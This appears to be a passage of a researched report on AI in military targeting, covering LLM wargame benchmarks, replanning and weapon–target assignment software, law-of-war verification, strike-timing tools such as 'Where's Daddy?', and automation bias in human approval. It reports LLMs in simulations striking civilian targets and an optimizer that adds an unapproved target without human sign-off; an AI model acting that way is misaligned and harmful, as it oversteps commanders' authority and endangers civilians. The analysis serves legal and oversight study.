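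Strikes on dual-use targets were much more common, at 17.43 per simulation for LLaMA-3.1, 16.83 for GPT-4o and 14.77 for Gemini-2.5. These differences were not statistically significant. Attacking a dual-use target can be lawful, but it requires a careful assessment of civilian harm. In the number of civilian strikes, only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 differed significantly. LLaMA-3.1 was also significantly more likely than either of the other models to attack at least one civilian target, while GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 did not differ significantly on this measure.

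The choices became more harmful as the simulated wars went on. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three past attacks of the same kind. The average number of expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These estimates are rough and useful mainly for comparing models.

The results show that different models, given the same options, can choose different targets. They are weaker evidence of how often a model in a headquarters would propose an unlawful strike. Drinkall acknowledges that a menu on which about half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players for comparison. A validated target list would also not normally include a hospital. A model that only reordered such a list could not choose one, though it could still rank a power station above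 an airbase.

#### Newer tests

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The models wrote their own plans instead of choosing from a list of options. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law of war in 92.0 percent of the situations that tested it, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0 percent. The weakest model, which was small enough to run on a laptop, complied in 31.0 percent. Models that broke the rules had usually failed to identify that a rule applied.

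The plan quality scores combine target selection with timing, the use of resources and the protection of friendly forces, so a high score does not show that a model chose the right targets. Three of the tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, also served as the judges. They followed checklists written by military lawyers and scored by average or majority vote, which limits favoritism but does not rule it out.

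*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know the rules, using 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military documents on the law of war, the use of force and professional ethics. The models scored between 81.1 and 95.4 percent. GPT-4o tied for the highest score, yet it had attacked civilian targets in a third of Drinkall's simulations. The two tests are too different to compare exactly, but a model that can state a rule may still not apply it when choosing a target.

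None of these tests reproduces a working headquarters. A deployed model has its own instructions and databases, and may have had extra military training. Officers review its output, and a board may have removed unlawful targets before the model ranks the rest. These safeguards could make real errors rarer than the simulated ones. But Drinkall did not simulate uncertain information, and incomplete or outdated intelligence could make real errors more common.

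None of the three tests measures how often the top six targets change when a model ranks the same forty target folders several times, with the commander's guidance reworded each time. An armed force could learn more about ranking by running such a test.

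## Which changes to an approved plan need a new human decision?

A change to an approved plan clearly needs a new human decision when it sends a weapon to a target that nobody has approved. If software makes that change by itself, it has selected a target. Changing the route, aircraft or weapon does not affect the choice of target, so it does not make a weapon autonomous under either the American or the Geneva definition. Such changes can still endanger different civilians, and the law of war may then require staff to repeat some of the checks behind the original approval.

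### Five kinds of change

Armed forces replan constantly, because aircraft break down, weather closes in and targets move. Software that revises a plan during an operation could make five kinds of change:

1. It sends a different aircraft, or the same aircraft by a different route.
2. It uses a different weapon, or aims at a different part of the target.
3. It diverts a weapon to another target on the approved list.
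4. It pursues the members of an approved group that has scattered.
5. It attacks something that nobody has approved.

Changing the route or aircraft does not change the selected target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) likewise says that a system is not an autonomous weapon merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that people defined beforehand.

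Sari treats the choice of weapon as a decision about the means of attack, not about the target. The choice of aim point is usually also about means, but the distinction can be unclear when the target is large. For example, software might move the aim point 80 meters, from one bunker in an ammunition depot to the next. If the commander approved an attack on the whole depot, the target is unchanged, but if the commander approved only the first bunker, the second is a new target.

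Swapping one approved target for another is harder to classify. American policy lets a semi-autonomous weapon prioritize targets that an operator has selected, which seems to permit the swap. Under the Geneva text, the answer may depend on whether approved targets in different places count as one specific group.

A weapon's settings can determine whether it swaps one approved target for another or adds a new one. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael that can recognize types of target. Normally, a pilot assigns each bomb a target before release. According to 2019 press reports cited by Sari, Rafael left it to the customer's policy and rules of engagement whether a bomb that could not find its target might attack another. Rafael also said that a future version might choose a secondary target automatically. This would be a swap if the bomb had to choose from a list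 of approved targets, but it would add a target if the bomb could choose any nearby object of the right type.

| Change | Does a person's selection still cover the attack under US policy? | Does the Geneva exclusion still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| New route or aircraft | Yes | Yes |
| New weapon or aim point | Yes, if the aim point is on the approved target | Yes, on the same condition |
| Swap to another approved target | Probably | Probably, but not on Norway's reading if the targets are far apart |
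| Pursuit of a scattered group | Unclear | Unclear, unless people determined each member |
| Addition of an unapproved target | No | No |

### When an approved formation scatters

Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to look for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now search for the individual tanks, even within the area the brigade assigned them. According to the article, such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice of target. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the first plan would be responsible if the drones then broke the law of war.

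The answer should depend on how the drones find the tanks. If a reconnaissance drone tracked all six tanks continuously as the formation broke up, the drones attack the same six vehicles the operator selected, so the selection still holds.

If nobody tracked the tanks, the drones have to search for vehicles that look like them. A tank traveling at 30 kilometers an hour can cover 10 kilometers in 20 minutes, so by then the six could be anywhere in an area of more than 300 square kilometers. Other tanks may be there too. A drone that attacks the first tank it recognizes is choosing from a type of target, and American policy does not accept a type of target as a specific target group. Limiting the swarm to six attacks would not solve this, because the drones would still choose which tanks to attack.

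Other tanks from the same army may be lawful targets, and the commander may be glad to have them destroyed, but attacking them requires a different decision from the one the commander made. The commander could have given broader approval in advance, for attacks on any tank in that area for the next half hour. The drones would then operate as autonomous weapons, and American policy would require the senior review unless an exemption applied.

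### How an optimizer adds a target

Replanning software may have to solve the weapon–target assignment problem, which means matching weapons with targets to get the best expected result. The software needs a value for each target and an estimate of how likely each weapon is to succeed against it. There are more than 3.6 million ways to send ten weapons to ten targets, one each, but the Hungarian algorithm, from 1955, can find the best one without trying them all. The problem becomes harder when the value of one match depends on the others, for instance when two weapons attack the same target.

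Such a program can add a target. Suppose a headquarters has two weapons, each with a 0.8 chance of success against any target. The commander has approved target X, worth 10 points, and target Y, worth 6. Sending one weapon to each gives an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 12.8. Sending both to X would give only 9.6, because the second weapon adds value only if the first fails.

Then a drone detects a missile launcher, Z, which is on no list. The program's rules give launchers a value of 9.

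| Where the two weapons go | Expected value |
|---|---|
| X and Y | 12.8 |
| X and Z | **15.2** |
| Y and Z | 12.0 |

The program drops Y and adds Z. This correctly solves the problem its designers set, but the calculation doesn't include who approved which targets. If the command software carries out the change without asking anyone, software has selected Z for attack, even though a person set the value of launchers in general.

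The designers could prevent this by letting the program assign weapons only to approved targets. It would then keep X and Y, and could show an officer that approving Z would raise the expected value by 2.4 points but require dropping the strike on Y. The officer should also consider the loss of that strike, because the approved list is an order to attack under NATO doctrine. Dropping Y therefore departs from the commander's order even if no new target replaces it.

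The program might make the same change even if the identification of Z were much less certain. Suppose there is only a 70 percent chance that the vehicle is a launcher, and that anything else it might be is worth nothing. Striking X and Z now has an expected value of 8 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 9 = 13.04, still more than 12.8. The program would switch at any confidence above two-thirds, because hitting a farm truck by mistake carries no penalty beyond the missed opportunity. A designer could subtract points for such a mistake, but someone would have to choose how many, and that choice could determine which target is struck. At 70 percent confidence, a penalty of just over one point would keep Y in the plan.

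### A language model that reassigns interceptors

In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, researchers at the German Aerospace Center gave this kind of problem to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Conventional solvers need someone to decide how much distance, speed, threat and priority each count. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could balance these factors without being given weights.

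In the simulation, ten interceptors defended three sites, such as air bases or command posts, against ten incoming targets. In each round, the model received the movements of interceptors and targets, the previous interceptor-target pairs, the time until each target would reach its site, the threat levels and the priority of each site. It had to output a row of ten numbers, one target for each interceptor.

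If an answer was malformed, the checking software prompted the model again. After repeated errors or delays, a conventional solver took over. The model usually replied in one to two seconds.

The interceptors stopped all ten targets within 290 simulated seconds, before any reached a protected zone. The Hungarian algorithm and two other conventional methods performed about as well, though the researchers published no figures for the comparison. The result therefore supports the claim that a language model can do this job in a simple case, but not the paper's broader claim that it improves consistency and adaptability.

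The test was also easy. It used a single two-dimensional scenario in which the targets did not maneuver and a central coordinator knew exactly where everything was. The model started from a conventional solver's assignment and was instructed to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. It made no unnecessary switches, but a program that copied the first assignment might have done equally well, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the model would replan when the situation changed sharply. The researchers left thorough benchmarking and evasive targets to later work.

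The model changed only which interceptor went after which target. It could not add a target, because its answer had to refer to the ten incoming ones. The checking software, however, could in principle change a target by accident, because it forces numbers that are too high back into the permitted range. If the model answered "12" when only ten targets existed, the software would change the answer to target 10. With ten interceptors, a later check that every target has at least one would probably catch the mistake, but the procedure relaxes that check when targets outnumber interceptors, as they usually do in a headquarters that is short of weapons.

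### What the law of war requires after a change

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the people who plan an attack or decide on it must take every feasible step to verify that its target is a military objective. They must also choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimize incidental harm to civilians, and they must not launch an attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. Sari describes the duty to verify as customary international law too, which would bind states outside the protocol, such as the United States.

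"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. The negotiators rejected an absolute duty to identify targets correctly, so an attacker who takes every feasible step and still makes a mistake has not broken this rule.

These duties continue after approval, as national military manuals cited by Sari make explicit. The British manual requires staff to review target lists constantly, and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit deploys elsewhere. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state that forces must still verify a target after it is put on an approved list. Under the Norwegian manual, forces that lose sight of a person they mean to attack must identify that person again.

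The British manual also places the duty on anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier. Software has no legal obligations, so when it uses that discretion, the duty would presumably fall on the people who set its limits and decided to let it replan.

#### Which checks to repeat

Sari divides verification into four elements. Attackers gather information about the target, assess how reliable it is, decide whether the target legally qualifies as a military objective, and confirm that the object they are about to hit is the one they checked, a step he calls individuation. Judged by these elements, some changes to an approved plan require much more new work than others.

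| Change | Elements of verification to repeat | Estimate of civilian harm |
|---|---|---|
| New route or aircraft | Confirming the object, since a different crew or sensor must find it | Repeat if the weapon will arrive from another direction |
| New weapon or aim point | Confirming that the new aim point is on the approved target | Repeat |
| Swap to another approved target | Updating the information and judging its reliability; legal status, if anything has changed; confirming the object | Update for the new target |
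| Pursuit of a scattered group | New information, its reliability and confirmation for each member | Repeat for each member's new surroundings |
| Addition of an unapproved target | All four, from the beginning | Make a first estimate |

The table applies only if the original information is still current. Staff must renew outdated information even if the plan has not changed.

The effort also depends on the type of target. A tank remains a military objective when it drives into a wood, so its legal status needs little reassessment. A house that the enemy uses as a command post is a military objective only because of that use. The ICRC warns that identifying such targets depends on subtle signs that a generalized target profile captures poorly. When software switches from a tank to a command post in a house, the legal question therefore goes from easy to difficult, even if both targets were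 on the approved list.

The definitions are a poor guide to the law. For example, replacing a small bomb with a large one doesn't select a target or make anything autonomous, but it may make a lawful attack on a depot unlawful if there are homes across the street. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, a changed weapon solution already goes back to the authority that approves engagements, and this rule makes as much sense when a program proposes the change.

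The confidence figure for the unlisted launcher also matters, and states disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Sari reports that Norway requires a target to be more likely lawful than not, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. A figure of 70 percent would meet the Norwegian threshold but might not meet the French or Spanish one. Sari thinks a fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty required should vary with the military advantage and the danger of misidentification. If he is right, no single number built into a replanning program would be correct for every target.

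Replanning software also complicates the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. The software may receive a drone image of a bus stopping beside the target while the officers are looking at something else. The treaty doesn't make clear whether a fact has "become apparent" when it has reached a machine but no person. A commander who lets software redirect weapons in flight would be wise to require it to report such facts, since the link used to redirect the weapons could also be used to call off the attack.

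### Can software make the legal assessment?

The Red Cross holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. According to the ICRC paper, the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which target it will attack or exactly when. The user must therefore judge every possible strike beforehand, for the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC argues that this is realistic only under strict limits on where the weapon operates and what it may attack.

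By that standard, a commander who wanted to let an agent add to the plan any launcher it finds in a province during the next day would first have to be satisfied that every resulting strike would be lawful, including one on a launcher parked beside a school. The paper does not cover decision-support systems, so this argument applies directly only if the agent and the weapons it commands count as one weapon system.

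The Red Cross accepts that machines can perform technical tasks, but Sari objects that technical tasks are hard to separate from legal ones. For example, a weapon that compares a radar signal with a library of enemy radars, and attacks only if the match exceeds a set level of confidence, already carries out part of the verification that Article 57 requires.

Sari's more serious objection is that when people activate a weapon that will choose its own target, they have no particular object to verify. The duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack, and a finding that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the shape on the screen is a launcher or a truck. If only people may make the legal assessment, and they must finish it before activation, no attack with an autonomous weapon could ever comply with that duty. Neither the Red Cross nor most states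 accept that conclusion, so Sari argues that they should give up the claim that machines may never perform legal assessments.

The Red Cross could reply that a narrow enough mission leaves the machine little to assess. If people establish that the only radars in a stretch of sea belong to enemy warships, the weapon just finds an object whose legal status they have already decided. That reply works for radars at sea but is much weaker for vehicles near a village, where the main danger is mistaking one kind of object for another.

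Sari describes three ways commanders can handle the checks that remain after a weapon is activated. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person who decides, make the assessment itself, or break off the attack whenever it detects a possible danger to civilians. He considers current AI unable to make the value judgments needed to weigh civilian harm, and notes that breaking off would severely limit a weapon's usefulness. Asking a person takes time, but he thinks the duty to do everything feasible requires it, other things being equal, when it is feasible to ask and a person can verify the target more reliably than a machine.

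The two positions are therefore close for much of a headquarters' replanning. The agent in the fictional headquarters planned to strike the launcher in eleven minutes, which is long enough for the commander to look at the video and the nearby houses. The Red Cross would require a person to decide, and so would Sari if the commander could identify the vehicle more reliably than the software. Their disagreement matters most when the launcher is about to fire, or when interceptors need new targets every second or two and nobody could review each change in time.

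## Is choosing the moment of a strike part of the decision to strike?

Choosing the moment is part of the decision to strike if a different moment would change what the commander weighed before approving the attack, such as the number of civilians nearby. If a two-minute delay would not change any of those factors, the timing is a detail of execution. The main definitions of an autonomous weapon do not make this distinction. Under American policy, a weapon can still count as semi-autonomous if it controls when to fire at a target that a person selected.

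Timing optimization means calculating or choosing when a strike should take place, and much of it is arithmetic. If a commander wants three aircraft to strike at 02:00 and they need 120, 90 and 45 minutes to arrive, they must leave at midnight, 00:30 and 01:15. Large operations involve many such calculations. In ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield*, a senior Israeli military official says Israel could not have carried out its recent strikes in Iran and Lebanon at that scale without automated tools that can synchronize hundreds of actions at once. The official also says some AI agents are already in use in undisclosed systems, but the article does not link them to strike timing.

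### Recommending, waiting and releasing

When software only recommends a time, as the agent in the fictional headquarters did, an officer still chooses when to strike. But the officer can compare the recommended time with a later one only if the screen shows both.

Software can also hold an approved strike until certain conditions are met, which is called conditional release. A commander might approve an attack on a railway bridge "after midnight, once the last train has crossed". The commander has chosen the target and the conditions, and the software decides whether the conditions hold. It can check the time with a clock, but it needs a camera and some way of recognizing trains to detect that the last one has crossed. If the condition were "when the risk to civilians is low", the software would also have to decide what counts as low.

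In the third arrangement, the software releases the weapon at the moment it calculates to be best. The commander has decided only that forces should attack this target at some point. The software weighs the chance of success against the other factors its designers included, and nobody knows which moment it has chosen until the weapon is on its way.

A precise condition can have almost the same effect. If a commander orders a strike "when the chance of success passes 85 percent," the software calculates that chance, and the commander may have no idea what else will be true at that moment, even though the order sounds like conditional release.

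### From 02:00 to 08:00

A commander approves a 02:00 strike on a command post at the edge of a town. Fog limits the chance of success to 70 percent, and staff expect one civilian nearby, a night watchman. By 08:00 the fog will have lifted and the chance will be 90 percent, but staff expect six civilians to be at a bus stop outside. The scheduling software maximizes the chance of success, so it moves the strike to 08:00.

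The commander accepted a danger to one civilian for a 70 percent chance of success. The target and the weapon are still the same, and a log would show that the commander approved the attack, but nobody has decided whether a 90 percent chance justifies endangering six civilians. It might, if the command post is important enough, but the law of war requires someone to compare the expected harm with the expected military advantage, and both have changed.

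Adding civilians to the formula would not solve the problem. Suppose the software subtracts a fixed number of percentage points from the chance of success for each civilian expected nearby. It chooses 08:00 if that number is below 4 and stays with 02:00 if it is above 4. Whoever set the number has made the judgment about civilian harm for this strike and every other one the software schedules.

The formula could also leave out a better plan, which is to strike at night and try again a few minutes later if the first strike fails. Two independent attempts at 70 percent give a 91 percent chance of at least one success, slightly higher than the morning strike's. The force would need the second attempt only 30 percent of the time, so the average number of civilians exposed would be 1.3, counting the watchman twice if both strikes went ahead. This plan needs a second weapon and a target that stays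 where it is. An officer might think of it, but it would not be among the options in a program that only compares start times.

#### A time window or a harm ceiling

The commander could have prevented the unreviewed change by adding one line to the approval. With a time window of 01:00 to 04:00, moving the strike to 08:00 would have required the commander's approval. A ceiling of two expected civilians would have had the same effect in this case, but it would miss a delay that kept the estimate at two or below, just as the time window would miss a higher estimate within those hours.

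| Strike the software proposes | Window of 01:00 to 04:00 | Ceiling of two expected civilians |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00, one civilian expected | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 03:00, six expected because a family has arrived | Goes ahead | Goes back to the commander |
| 08:00, six expected | Goes back to the commander | Goes back to the commander |
| 08:00, six present but the software detects one | Goes back to the commander | Goes ahead |
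| 08:00, none expected | Goes back to the commander | Goes ahead |

A time window can be checked with only a clock, but it is unreliable when civilians arrive at an unusual hour. A ceiling on the number of people present accounts for such arrivals, provided the estimate is right. An approval with both limits would catch all three dangerous cases in the table, but it would sometimes delay a strike that would have harmed no civilians.

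Under American policy, autonomous weapons must already meet similar limits on time and area to pass senior review, but these limits do not apply to scheduling software in a headquarters if officials do not consider it part of a weapon system.

A delay can also make the target unlawful. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to purely civilian use before the strike. Neither a ceiling on harm to bystanders nor a wide time window would necessarily prevent the strike. Sari cites researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute who treat it as an open question how far ahead a commander may make the legal assessment, and whether someone must keep it current after activating an autonomous weapon.

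### "Where's Daddy?"

The best-known software for finding a moment to strike is an Israeli program reportedly called "Where's Daddy?". The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in an April 2024 *+972 Magazine* investigation, reproduced by the AI Incident Database. According to his anonymous intelligence sources, it was one of several programs that tracked thousands of people in Gaza at once. When a listed person came home, the program alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. Many of the names came from Lavender, a program that reportedly scored people on their suspected links to armed groups.

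One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. Sources also said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each suspected junior militant, without weighing each case. This limit is a harm ceiling, but it works more like a standing permission. The 08:00 strike would have been allowed even under a limit of 15.

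Others have confirmed parts of this account. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the Israeli military was using a tool that alerts operators when a target enters a particular place, but could not confirm any other technical details. It also warned that phone location data is not accurate enough to show that a specific person is in a specific place, partly because people in war zones often change phones. Sophia Goodfriend writes in the London Review of Books that her own sources confirmed that "Where's Daddy?" was widely used in Gaza.

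The Israeli military (IDF) told the *Guardian* that its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike. It said that information systems are merely tools for analysts and rejected the claim of "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes". It did not mention "Where's Daddy?" in its response or say whether it tracked when people were at home. The two accounts therefore conflict mainly over how carefully commanders weighed each strike.

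If the published account is right, "Where's Daddy?" recommended a time and an officer acted on it, so the software was not an autonomous weapon under the American or the Geneva definition. But the alert came when the target was at home, which was also when his family was most likely to be there. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, Emelie Andersin argues that setting up a system this way may be inconsistent with the law of war, including the duty to take precautions. An army could reply that it can find some fighters only at home, so it must strike them there or not at all. Commanders would still have a duty to decide whether each strike was worth the expected harm to the family.

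#### Waiting for someone to be alone

Waiting for the right moment can also spare the people around a target. *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (Bulos, 2026) describes the killing in February 2026 of Ahmad Turmus, a liaison between Hezbollah and residents of a village in southern Lebanon. According to his family, an Israeli officer phoned him while he was with relatives and asked whether he wanted to die with those around him or alone. He answered "Alone", walked out and drove away, and two missiles hit his car less than 30 seconds later. Israel acknowledged the attack and said he had been working to rebuild Hezbollah's military infrastructure, while his family said he was a former fighter in an administrative role. The same kind of tracking could support an order to strike a man when he comes home or to wait until he leaves.

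#### When the hour determines the targets

When the target is a meeting place, the time of a strike can determine whom it kills. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026), American and Israeli officers had planned to open the war by attacking a meeting between Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his closest advisers. They expected the meeting on the evening of February 28, but changed the time of the strike at the last minute because new intelligence indicated that the meeting had moved to the morning. The strike killed many senior officials as well as Khamenei, who was with family members.

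The report does not attribute this change to software. But a program that made it might have changed who was killed, because an evening strike on the same compound might have killed different people. The program would also have had to predict who would be there, since the Israeli jets flew from bases two hours away. Such predictions can fail, as they did a few days later when Israel bombed a building in Qom where dozens of members of the assembly that chooses the supreme leader were expected, but they had met online. An Israeli defense official said the strike was meant to stop the meeting, not to kill them.

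### Is release timing execution or engagement?

Armed forces have long let devices and subordinates set the moment of an attack. A time fuze detonates a shell a set number of seconds after firing. Artillery units at different distances fire at different moments so that their shells land together, and infantry officers tell soldiers to hold their fire until the enemy reaches a certain point. Most people would not say that the fuze or the soldiers had made the decision to attack. Software that delays a strike until a road is clear is arguably a more capable version of these methods, and it could make strikes safer.

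The opposing argument is that releasing a weapon begins the attack, so software that chooses the moment of release takes the last important step. A 2025 American working paper that Sari quotes describes autonomous weapons as able to "initiate and execute all actions necessary to engage the target". Until the weapon is released, a commander can cancel the strike by changing a computer entry, but it may be impossible to call the weapon back afterward.

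The second argument is right about the word "engage", but the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon also require the software to select the target. A program that chooses only when to attack a building a commander has selected does not meet them. Some delegations in Geneva wanted people to determine the moment of engagement too, but the chair's closing explanation left this out.

Mines show that the definitions give little weight to timing. The person who lays a mine doesn't know when it will explode or who will set it off. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a sensor reading triggers the force after a person has activated them. Sari excludes them because they react to whatever comes near and do not choose between targets. Both positions depend on how the device comes to attack a particular target, and neither treats uncertainty about timing as enough to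 make a weapon autonomous. However, the ICRC wants a treaty to limit how long autonomous weapons may operate.

The comparison with fuzes is convincing when the delay is short or the conditions are simple, because the commander can foresee the circumstances of the attack. It is much weaker for software that can wait six hours. A commander who approves a strike at 02:00 has a fairly clear idea of what the street will look like at 02:02, but may know almost nothing about who will be there at 08:00.

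### When there are only seconds to decide

Defensive weapons are the best case for letting a machine choose the moment. A missile flying at 300 meters a second covers 6 kilometers in 20 seconds. If ten arrive together, an officer who had to approve each shot would have an average of two seconds per missile. The crew of a gun like the Phalanx therefore makes its main decision earlier, by switching on the automatic mode, and supervises the gun while it fires.

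The ICRC describes safeguards that make it more acceptable to leave the timing of a strike to an autonomous weapon. Most autonomous weapons in use today operate only where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out, and an operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time. The timing is also easier to settle when the target is a missile heading for a ship, because the missile is a military objective throughout its flight and waiting would rarely make it safer to shoot down.

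None of this applies to the command post, which may be dangerous but will not hit anyone in the next 20 seconds. If a program selects 08:00 for the strike, there are still six hours to ask the commander. Launchers fall between the two cases. ynet describes an Israeli system called Tashan that identifies missile launchers immediately after they fire, so that forces can quickly find and destroy them. A launcher may drive away within minutes, which leaves little time for approval, but it may also have stopped beside a house, which is a reason to look before striking.

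Language models are poorly suited to decisions that allow the least time. The small model that assigned interceptors in the German Aerospace Center's simulation usually took one or two seconds to reply. A missile flying at 300 meters a second would travel 300 to 600 meters in that time. Language models are better suited to scheduling planned strikes, where a person usually has time to approve a new strike time.

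## Does human approval keep people in control?

Human approval keeps people in control only if the person approving could realistically reach a different decision from the software. A commander who has six hours to consider a new strike time may still approve it within seconds. In experiments, people often accept wrong advice from machines, but how often depends heavily on the task and on who is tested. There is less evidence from real strikes, and armed forces dispute some of it.

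Defenders of targeting software often argue that the software is only support if a person approves each strike. This is mostly right as a matter of definition. But the argument is also meant to reassure people that human judgment decides who gets attacked, and whether it does depends on what officers do when they receive a recommendation.

### What an approval needs

In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, written for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Marijan argues that commanders and operators need training, time, authority and institutional support to question what AI recommends. The legal scholar Villar adds in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* that they must know a target's context to judge whether an attack is lawful. The fictional headquarters could meet each of the four conditions that follow, or only appear to.

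| Condition | The commander can judge the launcher strike | The approval is a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Eleven minutes for one request | Eleven minutes for twenty requests |
| Independent information | The original drone video and a second sensor | Only the agent's summary |
| Competence | Knows which trucks look like launchers from above | Knows only the agent's confidence score |
| Freedom to refuse | Refusing takes one click and needs no excuse | Refusing requires a written defense to a superior |

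If one condition is missing, the others may not be enough. A well-trained commander with plenty of time who sees only the agent's summary can check whether it makes sense but not whether the vehicle is a launcher.

Villar argues that software undermines human judgment whenever it generates target profiles by itself, but not when it only displays information. This claim is too broad, because a headquarters can attach the original video to a recommendation for an officer to check. Her argument is stronger for a program that scores a person on many phone and surveillance records, because no officer could retrace that scoring in a few minutes.

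### How often do people accept wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, which was described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

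People who knew least about the technology changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after getting advice from the AI. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with moderate knowledge and fell to 16 percent among those who knew most. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the cadets switched to the AI's answer about 8 percent of the time when it was wrong, compared with about 18 percent for the survey group.

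People deferred to the machine much more often in two simulations reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and the instructions had reminded them that errors could kill children.

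When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58 percent of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67 percent in the second (423 participants). Accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. A humanlike appearance made little difference. Participants still changed their identification 65 percent of the time when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

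The two tasks differed in what people could check. In the easier aircraft rounds, which Kahn and colleagues used to measure automation bias, participants could see the features that determined the answer. In the drone simulation, nothing in the second image showed who was there, so participants could check the robot's assessment only against their memory. An officer who cannot see the evidence behind a recommendation is in a similar position, although real targeting involves far more information than either test.

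Even professionals can accept a wrong suggestion when the evidence is in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. If officers react the same way, they may check a targeting program's suggestions less carefully after a run of correct ones, and so miss a mistake.

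The effort needed to disagree matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. An approval screen that lets operators agree with one click but makes them fill in a form to refuse would create the same incentive.

### Does time pressure make it worse?

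The most relevant experiments on time pressure used a chatbot. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult the chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give wrong answers to some puzzles.

In the first study, people without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71 percent when it was set to answer correctly and 32 percent when set to answer wrongly. Participants who asked it for help accepted its wrong answers about 80 percent of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 percent, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

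In the second study, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They accepted wrong answers 72 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for participants without the limit. But regular users of the chatbot solved only 12 percent of the puzzles it got wrong if they had the time limit, compared with 20 percent if they did not.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, time pressure made people rely more on wrong AI output, although AI improved their performance overall. The experiment used a countdown, whereas pressure in a hospital usually comes from the number of cases waiting. A headquarters can face both at once, for example when a launcher is about to drive away and nineteen other requests are in the queue.

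In Shaw and Nave's third study, when participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right, they rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent without the rewards and feedback. They still accepted more than half. Officers rarely get such quick feedback, because a damage report may confirm that a weapon hit the building without showing who was inside.

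### Training, experience and too little trust

The West Point results are encouraging for armed forces, since officers can be trained. The cadets also changed their answers more often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when they were told it was still in testing (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference.

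Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not prove that training caused the cadets' lower error rate. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They were also much better at the task before receiving any advice, answering 77 percent correctly during practice compared with the public's 52 percent, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of that advantage.

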